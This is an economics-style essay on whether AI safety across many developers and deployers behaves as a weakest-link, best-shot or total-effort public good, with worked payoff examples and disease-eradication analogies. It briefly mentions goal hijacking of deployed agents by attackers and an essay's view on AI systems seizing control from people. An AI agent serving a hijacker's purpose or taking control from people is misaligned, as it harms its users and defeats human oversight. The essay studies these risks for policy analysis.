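# Is AI safety a weakest-link or best-shot problem across many deployers?

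## What it means for safety to depend on the weakest or the strongest actor

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and far more firms, public bodies and individuals use them. Any of them can be careful or careless. If three companies take great care and a thousand users of their models take almost none, how safe is everyone?

A danger is a weakest-link problem if a single careless actor undoes everyone else's work, and a best-shot problem if one good piece of work protects everybody, however little the rest do. Economists have studied such problems since the early 1980s, using examples such as floods, alliances and epidemics. Their tools apply fairly well to AI when the question is about a particular risk rather than "AI safety" in general.

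### The actors and what they share

A *developer* is an organisation that trains a general-purpose AI model, and a frontier lab is a developer of the most capable models. A *deployer* is anyone who puts a model to use or offers it to others, including a firm that adapts someone else's model. In the economic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a general-purpose creator, much like a developer, sets an AI model's initial safety and performance. Specialists, much like deployers, then refine it for their own uses.

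Real chains can be longer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, points out that the Australian Public Service increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft and the government agencies are both deployers, and any of these organisations could catch a fault or let it through. By the critique's reasoning, weaknesses in OpenAI's policy pass into the government offices at the end of the chain. Even if OpenAI acted flawlessly, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

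Some faults appear only when an organisation deploys a model. The forum post *Don't just aim for frontier labs* gives the example of goal hijacking, in which an attacker makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) serve the attacker's purpose. An agent can be hijacked only after it is deployed, and each organisation deploys agents in its own setting, which the main labs cannot reliably simulate.

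An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Its developer therefore cannot choose who deploys it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern such models, found significant disparities in safety practice across developers and jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. If every actor took equal care, the distinction between the weakest and the strongest would matter little.

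All these actors share a *public good*, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the standard example. Ocean fish don't qualify because a fish that one boat catches is lost to the others, and satellite networks don't because their owners can refuse service. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford and partner institutions, argues that protection from AI's dangers has much in common with a stable climate. A company that makes its systems safer pays the full cost, but people who paid nothing also benefit. Others may then be tempted into *free-riding*, which means enjoying protection that someone else pays for while contributing less themselves. The paper adds that although the protection is public, much of what goes into producing it, such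 as computing power, money and skilled staff, is scarce, and its owners can keep it to themselves.

### Three rules for combining efforts

The textbook theory of public goods added contributions together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. He called the function that turns separate contributions into a shared result a "social composition function". Sandler (2006), who applied the idea to defence, calls it an "aggregation technology". A plainer name is *aggregation rule*. Here x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the efforts of n actors, and X is the protection that all of them get.

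Under the *weakest-link* rule, protection equals the lowest effort:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along a stretch of the shore. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so any height the other residents add above that level is wasted. A convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship follows the same rule.

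Under the *best-shot* rule, protection equals the highest single effort:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If several laboratories are looking for a cure and one finds a good cure that everybody can take, the second-best cure adds nothing, and the laboratories that found none do no harm by failing.

Under the *total-effort* rule, protection depends on the sum:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. It gives the example of a single city wall whose strength depends on all the work its builders put in. A lazy builder weakens the wall a little, and a hard-working one can make up the difference.

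An invented example shows how far apart the rules are. On a scale of care from 0 to 10, the three careful labs score 9 each and the thousand careless deployers score 1 each.

| Situation | Weakest link | Best shot | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs at 9, deployers at 1 | 1 | 9 | 1,027 |
| All three labs rise to 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,030 |
| One deployer falls to 0 | 0 | 9 | 1,026 |
| Every deployer rises to 2 | 2 | 9 | 2,027 |

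Only figures in the same column can be compared, because the columns use different scales. If the weakest-link rule holds, further work at the labs does not improve safety, and one bad deployer is enough to cause a disaster. The deployers hardly matter if the best-shot rule holds. Under the total-effort rule, the labs supply 27 of the 1,027 points, less than 3 per cent, and the deployers contribute more because there are so many of them.

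There is reason to doubt that last result, because a plain sum counts a point of care at a lab the same as a point at a single deployer, yet a safeguard that a lab builds into its model may reach every deployer who uses it. Economists have weighted and intermediate rules for such cases. UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, lists eight aggregation technologies. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, ranked contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. In this scheme, the weakest-link rule puts all the weight on the smallest contribution, and the total-effort rule weights them all equally.

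X is only half of the calculation. In Varian's model it determines P(X), the probability that the system works, which rises with X but by less and less. Actor i gains a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so the actor's expected payoff is

P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

The only gain in the formula is the actor's own. A planner who cared about everyone would add up all the values before subtracting the costs, and would often want more effort than the actors choose.

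To predict what actors will choose, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Brooks reproduces a textbook example in which two people can each give up 1 to contribute to a weakest-link good, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If both contribute, each gains 1 overall, and neither would gain by stopping. If neither contributes, both stay at zero, and anyone who contributed alone would lose 1. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but both people are better off when they both contribute. The other two rules have quite different equilibria.

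Brooks points out that Anarchia, the island used as the standard illustration of the weakest-link rule, does not strictly obey it, which is awkward for the whole theory. A worried resident can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. Suppose two people own equal halves of a square island. If they cooperate, they need four side-lengths of dyke to ring it. If one of them walls off his own half, he builds three lengths instead of two, and his neighbour, who can shelter behind the inland dyke, builds two. Together they build five lengths instead of four, but the worried owner no longer depends on his neighbour's diligence.

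The objection is useful for deciding which AI risks are "weakest link." A hospital that checks its chatbot's answers protects its own patients, whatever a bank does with the same model, just as a landowner can build a dyke around his own land. The hospital has no similar way to protect itself against an epidemic that a stranger started with help from another firm's model. If a careful actor could protect itself from a risk on its own, the label is wrong, or at best describes only the part of the harm that spills over to others.

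### How the question reached AI

de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed what researchers had written about AI problems whose outcome depends on several actors at once. They found a sizable literature with little grounding in the social science of the subject. Much of it dealt with races, in which each competitor's wish to be first may pull against the general interest in safety. In a summary of the paper, de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, separates such races from problems like agreeing on a common technical platform, where everyone's interests mostly point the same way. He names further features that make cooperation easier or harder. One is whether suppliers can restrict a good to those who pay for it. Another is whether success depends mainly on a single actor or requires many to contribute something,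 which is Hirshleifer's question in outline.

Blomquist and colleagues went further and assigned parts of AI safety to the rules. They put the joint development of standards for assessing safety under "aggregate efforts", their term for total effort. They compared it with the control of chlorofluorocarbons, the aerosol chemicals, which needed both the countries that made them and those that used them to take part. They put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI under weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease arises in one place and crosses borders. They put research breakthroughs under best shot, including techniques for making systems robust and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

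The entry for breakthroughs is convincing if others can obtain and use the discovery, a condition that Blomquist and colleagues state themselves. Standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat them as a total-effort problem and want broad participation partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. But if developers can move freely, the rules that matter are those of the laxest country that will host them, which looks like a weakest-link problem. The argument about monitoring does not show that protection equals the lowest effort, even though unsafe development in one place may well endanger everyone. Under a strict minimum, a thousand careless developers would be no more dangerous than one, which is hard to believe, and a careless developer whose model can do very little would be as dangerous as a careless frontier lab.

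A larger limit is that standards, monitoring and breakthroughs are kinds of safety work, whereas an official usually starts from a risk, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen or a flood of fabricated news. The same kind of work may follow different rules for different risks. Monitoring against the terrorist may fail if one country leaves a gap, while monitoring for fabricated news may help roughly in proportion to how much of the news it covers. Blomquist and colleagues leave this open, asking in their research agenda which minimum requirements must hold everywhere to prevent catastrophic accidents or misuse, and how to classify monitoring systems as public goods.

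Economists have begun to model the relation between developers and deployers directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* found that a weak safety standard can backfire if it binds only the specialists who adapt a model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competition among the downstream firms, does not find that effect. Both studies are about how much the members of a supply chain will spend on safety, not how that spending adds up to protection for outsiders.

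### Several goods under one name

In *COVID-19 and Collective Action*, Sandler (2020) divided the response to the pandemic into distinct activities, including vaccine development, the search for treatments, quarantine and disease surveillance, and argued that the prospects for cooperation on each depend on its aggregation rule. Best-shot activities such as vaccine development, where one laboratory's success can serve the world, tend to turn out better than weakest-link activities such as quarantine, which is only as effective as its worst breach allows.

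"AI safety" is a collective name of the same sort. Blomquist and colleagues find public goods at several levels: the reliability of AI systems, scientific knowledge about them, and the institutions that govern them. Progress at one level does not necessarily carry over to the next. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, someone had already made the best-shot contribution by developing the methods, but the firms whose systems went wrong had not used them.

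The answer can also differ between risks even when the actors are the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers careful leading labs and less careful open-weight developers who are about six months behind them. The essay expresses only mild concern about AI systems seizing control from people, because if the leading labs' models were safe, they would have six months to warn people and prepare defences before equally capable open-weight models arrived. It expresses more concern about human misuse, such as hacking or bioterrorism.

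The reason for calm about takeover holds only if the leading labs learn to make their own models reliably do what people intend, and if six months is long enough to prepare. According to the essay, nobody yet knows how to make models do this reliably. A lead is less reassuring about misuse, because a person with a capable model on their own computer can use it without anyone's permission.

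## Who invests and who free-rides under each rule

How much effort each actor chooses follows from the payoff in Varian's model, P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ.

An actor who had to supply all the protection alone would keep adding it until one more unit cost more than it brought in. This stopping point is the actor's *stand-alone level*, where vᵢ·P′(X) = cᵢ. Here P′(X) is the rate at which the chance of success rises as protection grows. Because P′(X) shrinks as protection grows, an actor with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, has a higher stand-alone level.

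Suppose ten firms deploy the same AI model and share one risk. Each unit of effort costs a firm 1. Nine of the firms value a safe outcome at 20, and the tenth values it at 2. Let the chance of a safe outcome be P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the amount of protection. Failure is then certain without protection, and each further unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. Since P′(X) = e^(−X), which is also the chance of failure, a firm acting alone stops when its value multiplied by that chance falls to 1. Each of the nine stops at X = ln 20 = 3.00, where the chance of failure is 1 in 20. The tenth stops at X = ln 2 = 0.69, where it is still 1 in 2.

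The tenth firm may be no more reckless than the others, because v includes only a firm's own potential losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images made without their consent, and that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing them. A firm can have a small v and still be very dangerous if its failures mostly hurt people outside the firm.

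In the table, the optimum is the effort that makes the ten payoffs, added together, as large as possible.

| Rule and outcome | Effort | Chance of failure | Net benefit to the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, equilibrium | 3.00 in total | 5% | 169.9 |
| Total effort, optimum | 5.20 in total | 0.5% | 175.8 |
| Best shot, equilibrium | 3.00 by one of the nine | 5% | 169.9 |
| Best shot, optimum | 5.20 by one firm | 0.5% | 175.8 |
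| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 0.69 each | 50% | 84.1 |
| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Weakest link, optimum | 2.90 each | 5.5% | 143.0 |

### Total effort: the keenest actor pays

When efforts add up, each firm tops up the total to its own stand-alone level if the others have not already supplied that much. If the total has reached 2, the tenth firm already has far more protection than it would supply on its own, so it contributes nothing. Each of the other nine still wants more, so the total rises until it reaches 3.00. Varian's general result is that the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the reliability of the whole system, and everyone else free-rides. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022), a study of networks that no single party runs, restates the result for any number of players.

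In the example, nine firms tie for the highest ratio, so the model determines their total but not how they divide it. One firm might do everything, or each might do a third of a unit.

A planner who counted all ten values would multiply the chance of failure by their sum, 182, instead of by 20, and would stop at X = ln 182 = 5.20. No firm goes that far by itself. Raising effort from 3.00 to 4.00 would cut the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 1.8 per cent. This is worth about 5.8 to the group, but it is worth only 0.63 to one of the nine and costs that firm 1.

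Even 5.20 is too low if people outside the group can get hurt. If a failure would also do 1,000 worth of harm to outsiders, the best total for everyone is ln 1,182 = 7.07, with a chance of failure below 0.1 per cent. The ten firms still stop at 3.00 because their own payoffs haven't changed.

Varian also notes that the wrong actor may do the work. A planner would give the whole job to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, but in equilibrium the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does it. Suppose effort costs the tenth firm only 0.5 per unit. Its ratio rises to 4, still well below 20, so it still contributes nothing while the others do the same work at twice the cost. A developer could be in this position if it could repair a fault once, at low cost, for all its customers, but lost little when the fault hurt them.

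### Weakest link: the least concerned actor sets the ceiling

Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the group's lowest level is wasted, so a firm never exceeds the lowest effort among the others, and matches it only if it is below the firm's own stand-alone level. The tenth firm, which has the lowest benefit-cost ratio, stops at 0.69. The other nine would each choose 3.00 on their own, but going above 0.69 would give them no extra protection, so they stop there too, and the chance of failure is 50 per cent.

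The firms want different amounts of safety but must all have the same amount. "Free-riding" is a poor description of this, because the tenth firm gains nothing from care that the others take beyond its own level, and none of the other nine can take less care without lowering its own protection.

The optimum also changes, because raising protection by one unit now takes a unit of effort from every firm and costs 10 instead of 1. A planner therefore stops when 182 times the chance of failure equals 10, which happens when each firm contributes ln 18.2 = 2.90 units of effort and the chance of failure is 5.5 per cent. Varian proves that, for this reason, the best achievable reliability is always lower under weakest link than under total effort. An official who has correctly classified a risk as weakest link should therefore expect more of it to remain than under total effort, even if policy works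 perfectly.

Moving from 0.69 to 2.90 would make each of the nine better off by 6.7 and the tenth worse off by 1.3. Hirshleifer, in his correction, compares the range between the two sides' preferred levels to a "contract curve", along which one party can gain only at the other's expense. But the nine would gain 60 in total, so they could compensate the tenth many times over. They could also help reduce its cost of care. If that cost fell by half, the tenth firm's ratio would rise to 4 and the chance of failure would drop to 25 per cent for everybody. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, study the case in which actors do not know one another's costs, and find that a more favourable range of likely costs for even one actor benefits all of them.

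The group may settle below the highest level its least concerned member will accept, although the example has so far assumed that it reaches that level. Suppose every firm is at 0.3. A firm that did more would spend money on effort that protects nobody, and a firm that did less would lose more in safety than it saved. So 0.3 is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is 0.1, and so is zero, as in the two-person example from Brooks. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove in general that every common level of effort from zero up to the lowest stand-alone level is an equilibrium.

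The figure of 0.69 is a ceiling, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. Varian thinks the top of the range is the natural outcome because every firm prefers it to any lower level. Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported this assumption. A firm that expects the others to be careless has no reason to be careful, so the group can remain at a level that every member, including the tenth firm, dislikes.

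Private precautions can make things worse. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, extend Varian's model to many players, each of whom can spend money on two things. "Self-protection" lowers the chance of a successful attack and contributes to the shared result. "Self-insurance", such as keeping backups, reduces only the player's own loss if an attack succeeds. Suppose one of the nine firms can pay 5 for a backup that cuts its loss from 20 to 2. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent, the backup saves the firm 0.9 on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 50 per cent, it saves 9, and the firm buys it.

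Once the firm has bought backup, it has only 2 left at stake, and its stand-alone level of care falls to 0.69. If the tenth firm then took more care, the insured firm would become the weakest link. Its customers, or others harmed by the model, may have no backup of their own.

### Best shot: one actor is enough, but which?

Now suppose the shared good is a test for a dangerous fault. Any firm can write one, all ten can use it, and only the best test counts. If one of the nine puts in 3.00, its net benefit is 16.0, while each of the other eight gets a benefit of 19 without contributing. None of the eight would gain by writing another test. The firm that wrote the test would not gain by stopping, because failure would then be certain.

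One firm contributes, the total is 3.00, and the chance of failure is 5 per cent, as under total effort. Varian therefore treats the two cases as equivalent, and adds that "obviously" the only contributor will be the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio. He is right that there will be only one contributor, but he is too quick to assume it will be that actor, and this assumption obscures the second trap.

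Cornes and Hartley find a separate equilibrium for each "potentially active" actor, meaning one whose stand-alone effort is high enough that nobody else would rather redo the work. Each of the nine firms can secure 16.0 by doing the work itself, so it will accept another firm's work only if that leaves it with at least as much, which requires an effort of 1.61 or more. The tenth firm would offer only 0.69, so one of the others would step in. Any of the nine could be the provider, so there are nine equilibria, and each of these firms prefers the eight in which another firm does the work.

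The provider also doesn't have to be the firm that values safety most. If the tenth firm instead valued safety at 6, it would put in ln 6 = 1.79 when acting alone and leave a 17 per cent chance of failure. Each of the other nine would like a lower chance. Under total effort, one of them would add the missing 1.21, but under best shot it would have to start again and put in the full 3.00, which is more than the improvement is worth to it. A mediocre test can therefore keep a good one from being written, an equilibrium that Varian's shortcut rules out.

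If the nine cannot agree on who should go, they face the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game devised by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. Each player either goes to the trouble of doing the whole job or does nothing, and one volunteer is enough. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of drivers who pass a broken traffic signal, each wondering whether to telephone the authorities or assume that somebody else has. The game has only one equilibrium in which all players behave alike, and in it each volunteers with the same probability.

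If each firm in the example must choose between the full effort of 3.00 and none, the tenth firm never volunteers, because the job costs more than safety is worth to it. Each of the other nine is indifferent when the cost, 3.00, equals the benefit of 19 multiplied by the chance that none of the other eight has volunteered. That chance is therefore about 16 per cent, so each of the nine volunteers about 21 per cent of the time. Nobody does the job in 13 per cent of cases, and exactly one firm does it in 29 per cent. In the other 58 per cent, two or more firms do it and all but one of them waste their money. The overall chance of failure is 17 per cent, against 5 per cent if the firms had named a provider.

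Firms can also wait to see whether another acts first. *Multiplayer War of Attrition* (Li, 2023) analyses a waiting game among players who differ and are unsure of one another's circumstances. In its only equilibrium, one player may provide the good at once, while each of the others waits for at least some period of its own. The differences between players help determine who acts first, but they do not guarantee that anyone acts promptly.

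Cornes and Hartley show that a payment can sometimes settle who provides the good. In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and either could be the provider. If the first provides, he spends 4 on the good, and his payoff is 16 while hers is 32. If he instead gives her 4, her income rises to 12 and she becomes the only possible provider. She spends 6 on the good, and his payoff rises to 24 and hers to 36. Neither has to guess what the other will do.

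### What changes as the group grows

Varian finds that under the total-effort rule, adding identical actors doesn't change their combined effort in equilibrium. A hundred firms that each value safety at 20 stop at a combined effort of 3.00, just as one firm would, because each considers only its own benefit. The optimal effort rises with the number of firms because they all benefit from the same protection. For a hundred firms it is ln 2,000 = 7.60, which would cut the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000.

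Under weakest link, identical actors have no such gap. If all ten firms valued safety at 20, the highest equilibrium and the optimum would both be 3.00, as they would for a thousand firms. Each extra firm adds 20 to the benefit of protection and 1 to the cost of raising it, so the optimum doesn't change. In this model, a weakest-link risk among similar actors hardly needs a policy, provided the group reaches its best equilibrium.

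Varian models actors who differ by drawing them at random from a population with varying costs, and the same reasoning applies if their values vary. Suppose one firm in ten is unconcerned, valuing safety at only 2, and the rest are keen. Under total effort a group needs only one keen member, and two firms picked at random include one 99 per cent of the time. Under weakest link a single unconcerned member brings everyone's effort down to 0.69. A group of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one such member, and a group of fifty has a 99.5 per cent chance. Varian concludes that as systems grow, they become increasingly reliable under total effort and increasingly unreliable under weakest link.

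Under weakest link, a larger group may find it harder to reach a high-effort equilibrium, even when all its members are identical. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, consider a game in which each player receives the lowest effort in the group, minus c for each unit of its own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as c is below 1. They select the equilibrium that maximizes the game's "potential", which here is the lowest effort minus c times the group's total effort. With n players, this is the highest possible effort if n·c is less than 1 and the lowest if n·c is more than 1.

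If n identical firms each value safety at 20 and pay 1 per unit of effort, the same criterion gives an effort of ln(20/n). For ten firms that is 0.69, with a 50 per cent chance of failure. Ten concerned firms would do as badly as nine concerned firms and one unconcerned one. With twenty or more firms, the effort is zero.

Cornes and Hartley reach a similar result by a different method. They study rules slightly softer than a strict minimum, each of which has only one equilibrium, and track that equilibrium as the rule approaches the strict minimum. When all n actors make the same effort under such a rule, one actor's extra unit raises the shared result by only about 1/n of a unit. Each actor therefore weighs 1/n of the benefit against the full cost, and does less as the group grows. In the simplest version of their example, each of nine actors would devote half its income to the good in the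 best equilibrium, but only a tenth in the equilibrium this method selects.

Neither method proves that real groups will behave this way, but both cast doubt on the comforting result about identical actors, which depends on assuming that a thousand firms can coordinate as easily as two.

Under best shot, the danger of a larger group is that each firm can leave the job to more others. If only two firms in the volunteering example could do the work, each would volunteer 84 per cent of the time, and nobody would act in 2.5 per cent of cases. With nine firms, nobody acts in 13 per cent of cases, and this share approaches 16 per cent as the number of firms grows. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that people in experiments do volunteer less in larger groups, as predicted, but that experiments typically do not find the job going undone more often.

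The same pattern appears when actors choose how much effort to make. *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) finds that among identical players who know one another's costs, having more active contributors tends to reduce both the effort each one makes and the amount of the good provided. If each player knows only its own cost, a player with any given cost also contributes less in a larger group, but players are better off on average, probably because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost.

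### What changes when one actor moves first

All of this assumes that the actors choose at the same time. In Varian's sequential version, the second of two actors sees what the first has done before choosing. Under total effort, the first actor's two sensible options are to supply its stand-alone level or to supply nothing and leave the work to the second.

If the less concerned actor goes first, it does nothing, and the more concerned one supplies everything, as it would have done anyway. If the more concerned actor goes first, it may instead leave the work to the other. Suppose it values safety at 20 and the second actor values it at 10. The first actor gets 16.0 if it does the work itself. If it does nothing, the second actor supplies ln 10 = 2.30, and the first gets 18 without supplying anything. It therefore does nothing, and the chance of failure rises from 5 to 10 per cent. If the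 second actor valued safety at only 2, the first would get just 10 by leaving the job to it, and so would do the work itself. In this example, the first actor does the work if the second values safety at less than about 5.

Under total effort, actors who move in sequence produce the same protection as those who move simultaneously, or less, and Varian recommends that the actor with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) found lower total contributions under sequential moves in one version of a two-person experiment, though first movers gained less from their position than the theory predicts.

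In an AI supply chain, the developer builds its safeguards before deployers add theirs, whether or not it is the more concerned party. If safety depends on the sum of their efforts and the deployers have enough at stake to make up a shortfall, the developer has a reason to leave the work to them. This holds only if the developer cannot easily add more safeguards later. Deployers who expect it to patch a hosted model next month may prefer to wait for the patch. The developer of an open-weight model cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, so its decision to do little is much more binding.

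For best shot, Varian again carries over the total-effort result. Under weakest link, moving in turn helps by eliminating every equilibrium except the best one, including those with little or no effort. The first mover knows that the other will match its effort up to the other's stand-alone level, so it has no reason to go below or above the lower of their two stand-alone levels. If the ten firms committed publicly one after another, they would all settle at 0.69, and the chance of failure would still be 50 per cent.

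## How to tell which rule a risk follows

The same ten firms can face a 5 per cent chance of failure under total effort and a 50 per cent chance under weakest link. An official who picks the wrong rule will expect the wrong amount of trouble and may send inspectors to the wrong firms. Five steps settle most cases:

1. Name the harm to be avoided.
2. List who could cause or prevent it.
3. Ask whether one actor's extra care can replace another's.
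4. Imagine the most careful actor doubling its effort, then the least careful one stopping, and see which changes the outcome.
5. Ask whether an adversary chooses where to strike.

Disease is a good practice case because epidemiologists can calculate fairly precisely how much protection is enough. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett combines their equations with game theory to ask when countries will manage to rid the world of an infection.

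### Step 1: name the harm

Changing which event counts as failure can change the rule, even when the machines stay the same. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes two attacks on a file-sharing network. If the attacker wants to slow a download, protection depends on the combined effort of all the machines supplying the file, so it follows the total-effort rule. If the attacker wants to make the file disappear, the attack fails if even one copy survives, so protection follows the best-shot rule.

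A health ministry that states its goal as "vaccination" has not finished this step, because vaccination can serve two goals that follow different rules. The ministry may want fewer cases at home, which Barrett calls control, or it may want the disease gone from every country, which is eradication.

If two careful people classify a risk differently and both have sound arguments, they are probably thinking of different harms.

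### Step 2: list who counts

An actor belongs on the list if it could cause the harm or help to prevent it. For AI, the main filter is the *capability threshold*, the level of ability below which a model cannot contribute materially to a given harm. If a model is below the threshold, its safeguards don't matter for that harm. The threshold differs from harm to harm. A small model that is useless for designing a pathogen may still write fabricated news well, so its developer belongs on the list for fabricated news but not the one for pathogens.

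Often far fewer actors can cause a harm than suffer from it. Barrett's list for eradication contains only the countries where the disease is endemic, meaning that it keeps circulating without new cases from abroad. Measles is endemic only in countries of at least half a million people, because smaller ones have too few births to keep supplying new people to infect. A small island with poor vaccination may have a bad outbreak, but it will not keep measles from dying out worldwide. Similarly, Blomquist and colleagues observe that most AI risks may originate in a handful of countries, although the consequences reach everyone.

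The list of developers with a model above the threshold also changes over time. While there is only one, the minimum, the maximum and the sum are all that developer's level of care, so years without an incident are no evidence about which rule will apply later. Suppose the developer scores 9 for care, and then a second developer, which scores 2, crosses the threshold. Protection is now 2 under weakest link, 9 under best shot and 11 under total effort. Adding a developer can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum. A risk that one careful lab could once handle alone, as if it were a best-shot problem, may therefore come to depend on the least careful of many.

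One can check the list by imagining that the supposed weakest actor disappeared. If nobody would be safer, and the actor was not helping to prevent the harm, it does not belong on the list.

### Step 3: ask whether care is interchangeable

If an extra unit of care from one actor fully makes up for a missing unit from another, the rule is total effort. If nothing the first actor does can make up for the second's missing care, the rule is weakest link. If the second actor's care is unnecessary once the first has done enough, the rule is best shot.

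For diseases, epidemiologists start from R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An infection dies out in a country once the immunised share of the population reaches a critical level:

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so the critical level is about 83 per cent. For measles R₀ can be more than twice as high, which puts the level at about 92 per cent or above. If pᵢ is the immunised share in country i, eradication requires

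min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c

A country that raises its polio vaccination coverage from 90 to 99 per cent cannot make up for one stuck at 60. The weakest-link rule applies here because people mix mostly with others in their own country. If people mixed evenly across the world, only the global average would matter.

Control is different, and much closer to total effort. In Barrett's model, an unvaccinated person's risk depends on a weighted average of infection at home and abroad, so vaccination in one country partly replaces vaccination in another. When other countries vaccinate more, a country's best response is to vaccinate less.

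Which rule a risk follows depends on whether one actor could make up for another's lack of care, regardless of whether it would want to. If the answer changes when care becomes cheaper or liability heavier, it describes the actors' incentives rather than the rule.

### Step 4: push at the top and at the bottom

If the most careful country doubles its vaccination budget after it has already passed the critical level, the prospects for eradicating the disease do not change. If the least careful country gives up, the disease survives there and can spread to other countries, as smallpox did when it returned from South Africa to Botswana, which had already eliminated it. Only the least careful country's change affects the outcome, so eradication is a weakest-link problem. In a best-shot problem, only the most careful country's change would matter.

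Total effort is easy to misread in this step. If the most careful actor doubles its effort from 9 units to 18, total effort rises by 9, but if an actor contributing 1 unit stops, it falls by only 1. The first change will look far more important even though every unit counts the same. Dividing each change in protection by the change in effort that produced it corrects for this.

### Step 5: ask whether an adversary chooses

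Suppose a hundred firms each guard a door to the same vault, and one door doesn't lock. An intruder who tries one door at random gets in once in a hundred attempts on average. An intruder who can inspect the doors first gets in every time. When an adversary can choose where to attack, security depends on the weakest defense rather than the average one, provided that he can find the weak point, reach it, and get what he came for through it.

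Many real attackers do not meet these conditions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which is hard to explain if security is a weakest-link problem. It argues that criminals who attack millions of people need to make a profit on average. Knowing a pet's name will get a criminal into a few bank accounts, but learning the names of a million people's pets costs far more than those accounts would yield. Such an attacker's profit depends on the sum of everyone's efforts at defense. Searching for the weakest point can be worthwhile for a terrorist who needs only one success, but often isn't for a fraudster who relies on volume. If careless actors are common but harm is rare, the analyst has probably assumed a more selective attacker than the real one.

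Defenders can sometimes prevent attackers from picking out the less protected targets. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) compares two kinds of burglar alarm. An alarm with a sign outside sends the burglar to another house. A hidden alarm does not make its owner's house a less likely target, but hidden alarms can deter burglars from the whole neighbourhood because no burglar knows which houses have them. The owner therefore has little reason to pay for one. The paper cites a study of hidden car-tracking devices, whose buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

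A virus chooses nothing, so this step leaves the verdict on eradication as it was.

Correctly identifying a weakest-link risk does not guarantee that the country doing the least will act. Once all the others have eliminated a disease, the last country considers only its own benefit from doing so, which has shrunk because fewer infections now arrive from abroad. Barrett shows that it may not eliminate the disease even when the world would gain and all the countries are alike. Smallpox eradication returned about 90 times its cost, yet the World Health Organization approved its initial budget by a margin of only two votes, and for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

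### Rules between the extremes

Step 4 often shows that both changes matter, but one matters more per unit of effort. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that pure weakest-link and best-shot rules are uncommon among international problems and that milder versions fit better. Under a *weaker-link* rule, an extra unit of effort does the most good when it comes from the lowest contributor, but units from others still help. Under a *better-shot* rule, it does the most good when it comes from the highest contributor.

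In a weaker-link example, one of two actors has contributed one unit and the other nothing, and each receives a benefit of 2. A second unit raises that benefit to 4 if the idle actor contributes it, but only to 3 if the first actor does. In a better-shot example, the same starting contributions give each actor a benefit of 4. A second unit raises it to 7 if the first actor contributes it, but only to 6 if the idle actor does.

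Arce and Sandler classify pest eradication, protection against computer viruses and treaty enforcement as weaker-link problems. Their better-shot examples include atmospheric monitoring and the polio vaccines, since Sabin's and Salk's were both useful even though one was presumably better.

One formula covers the whole range. Cornes and Hartley use the *constant-elasticity* form

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

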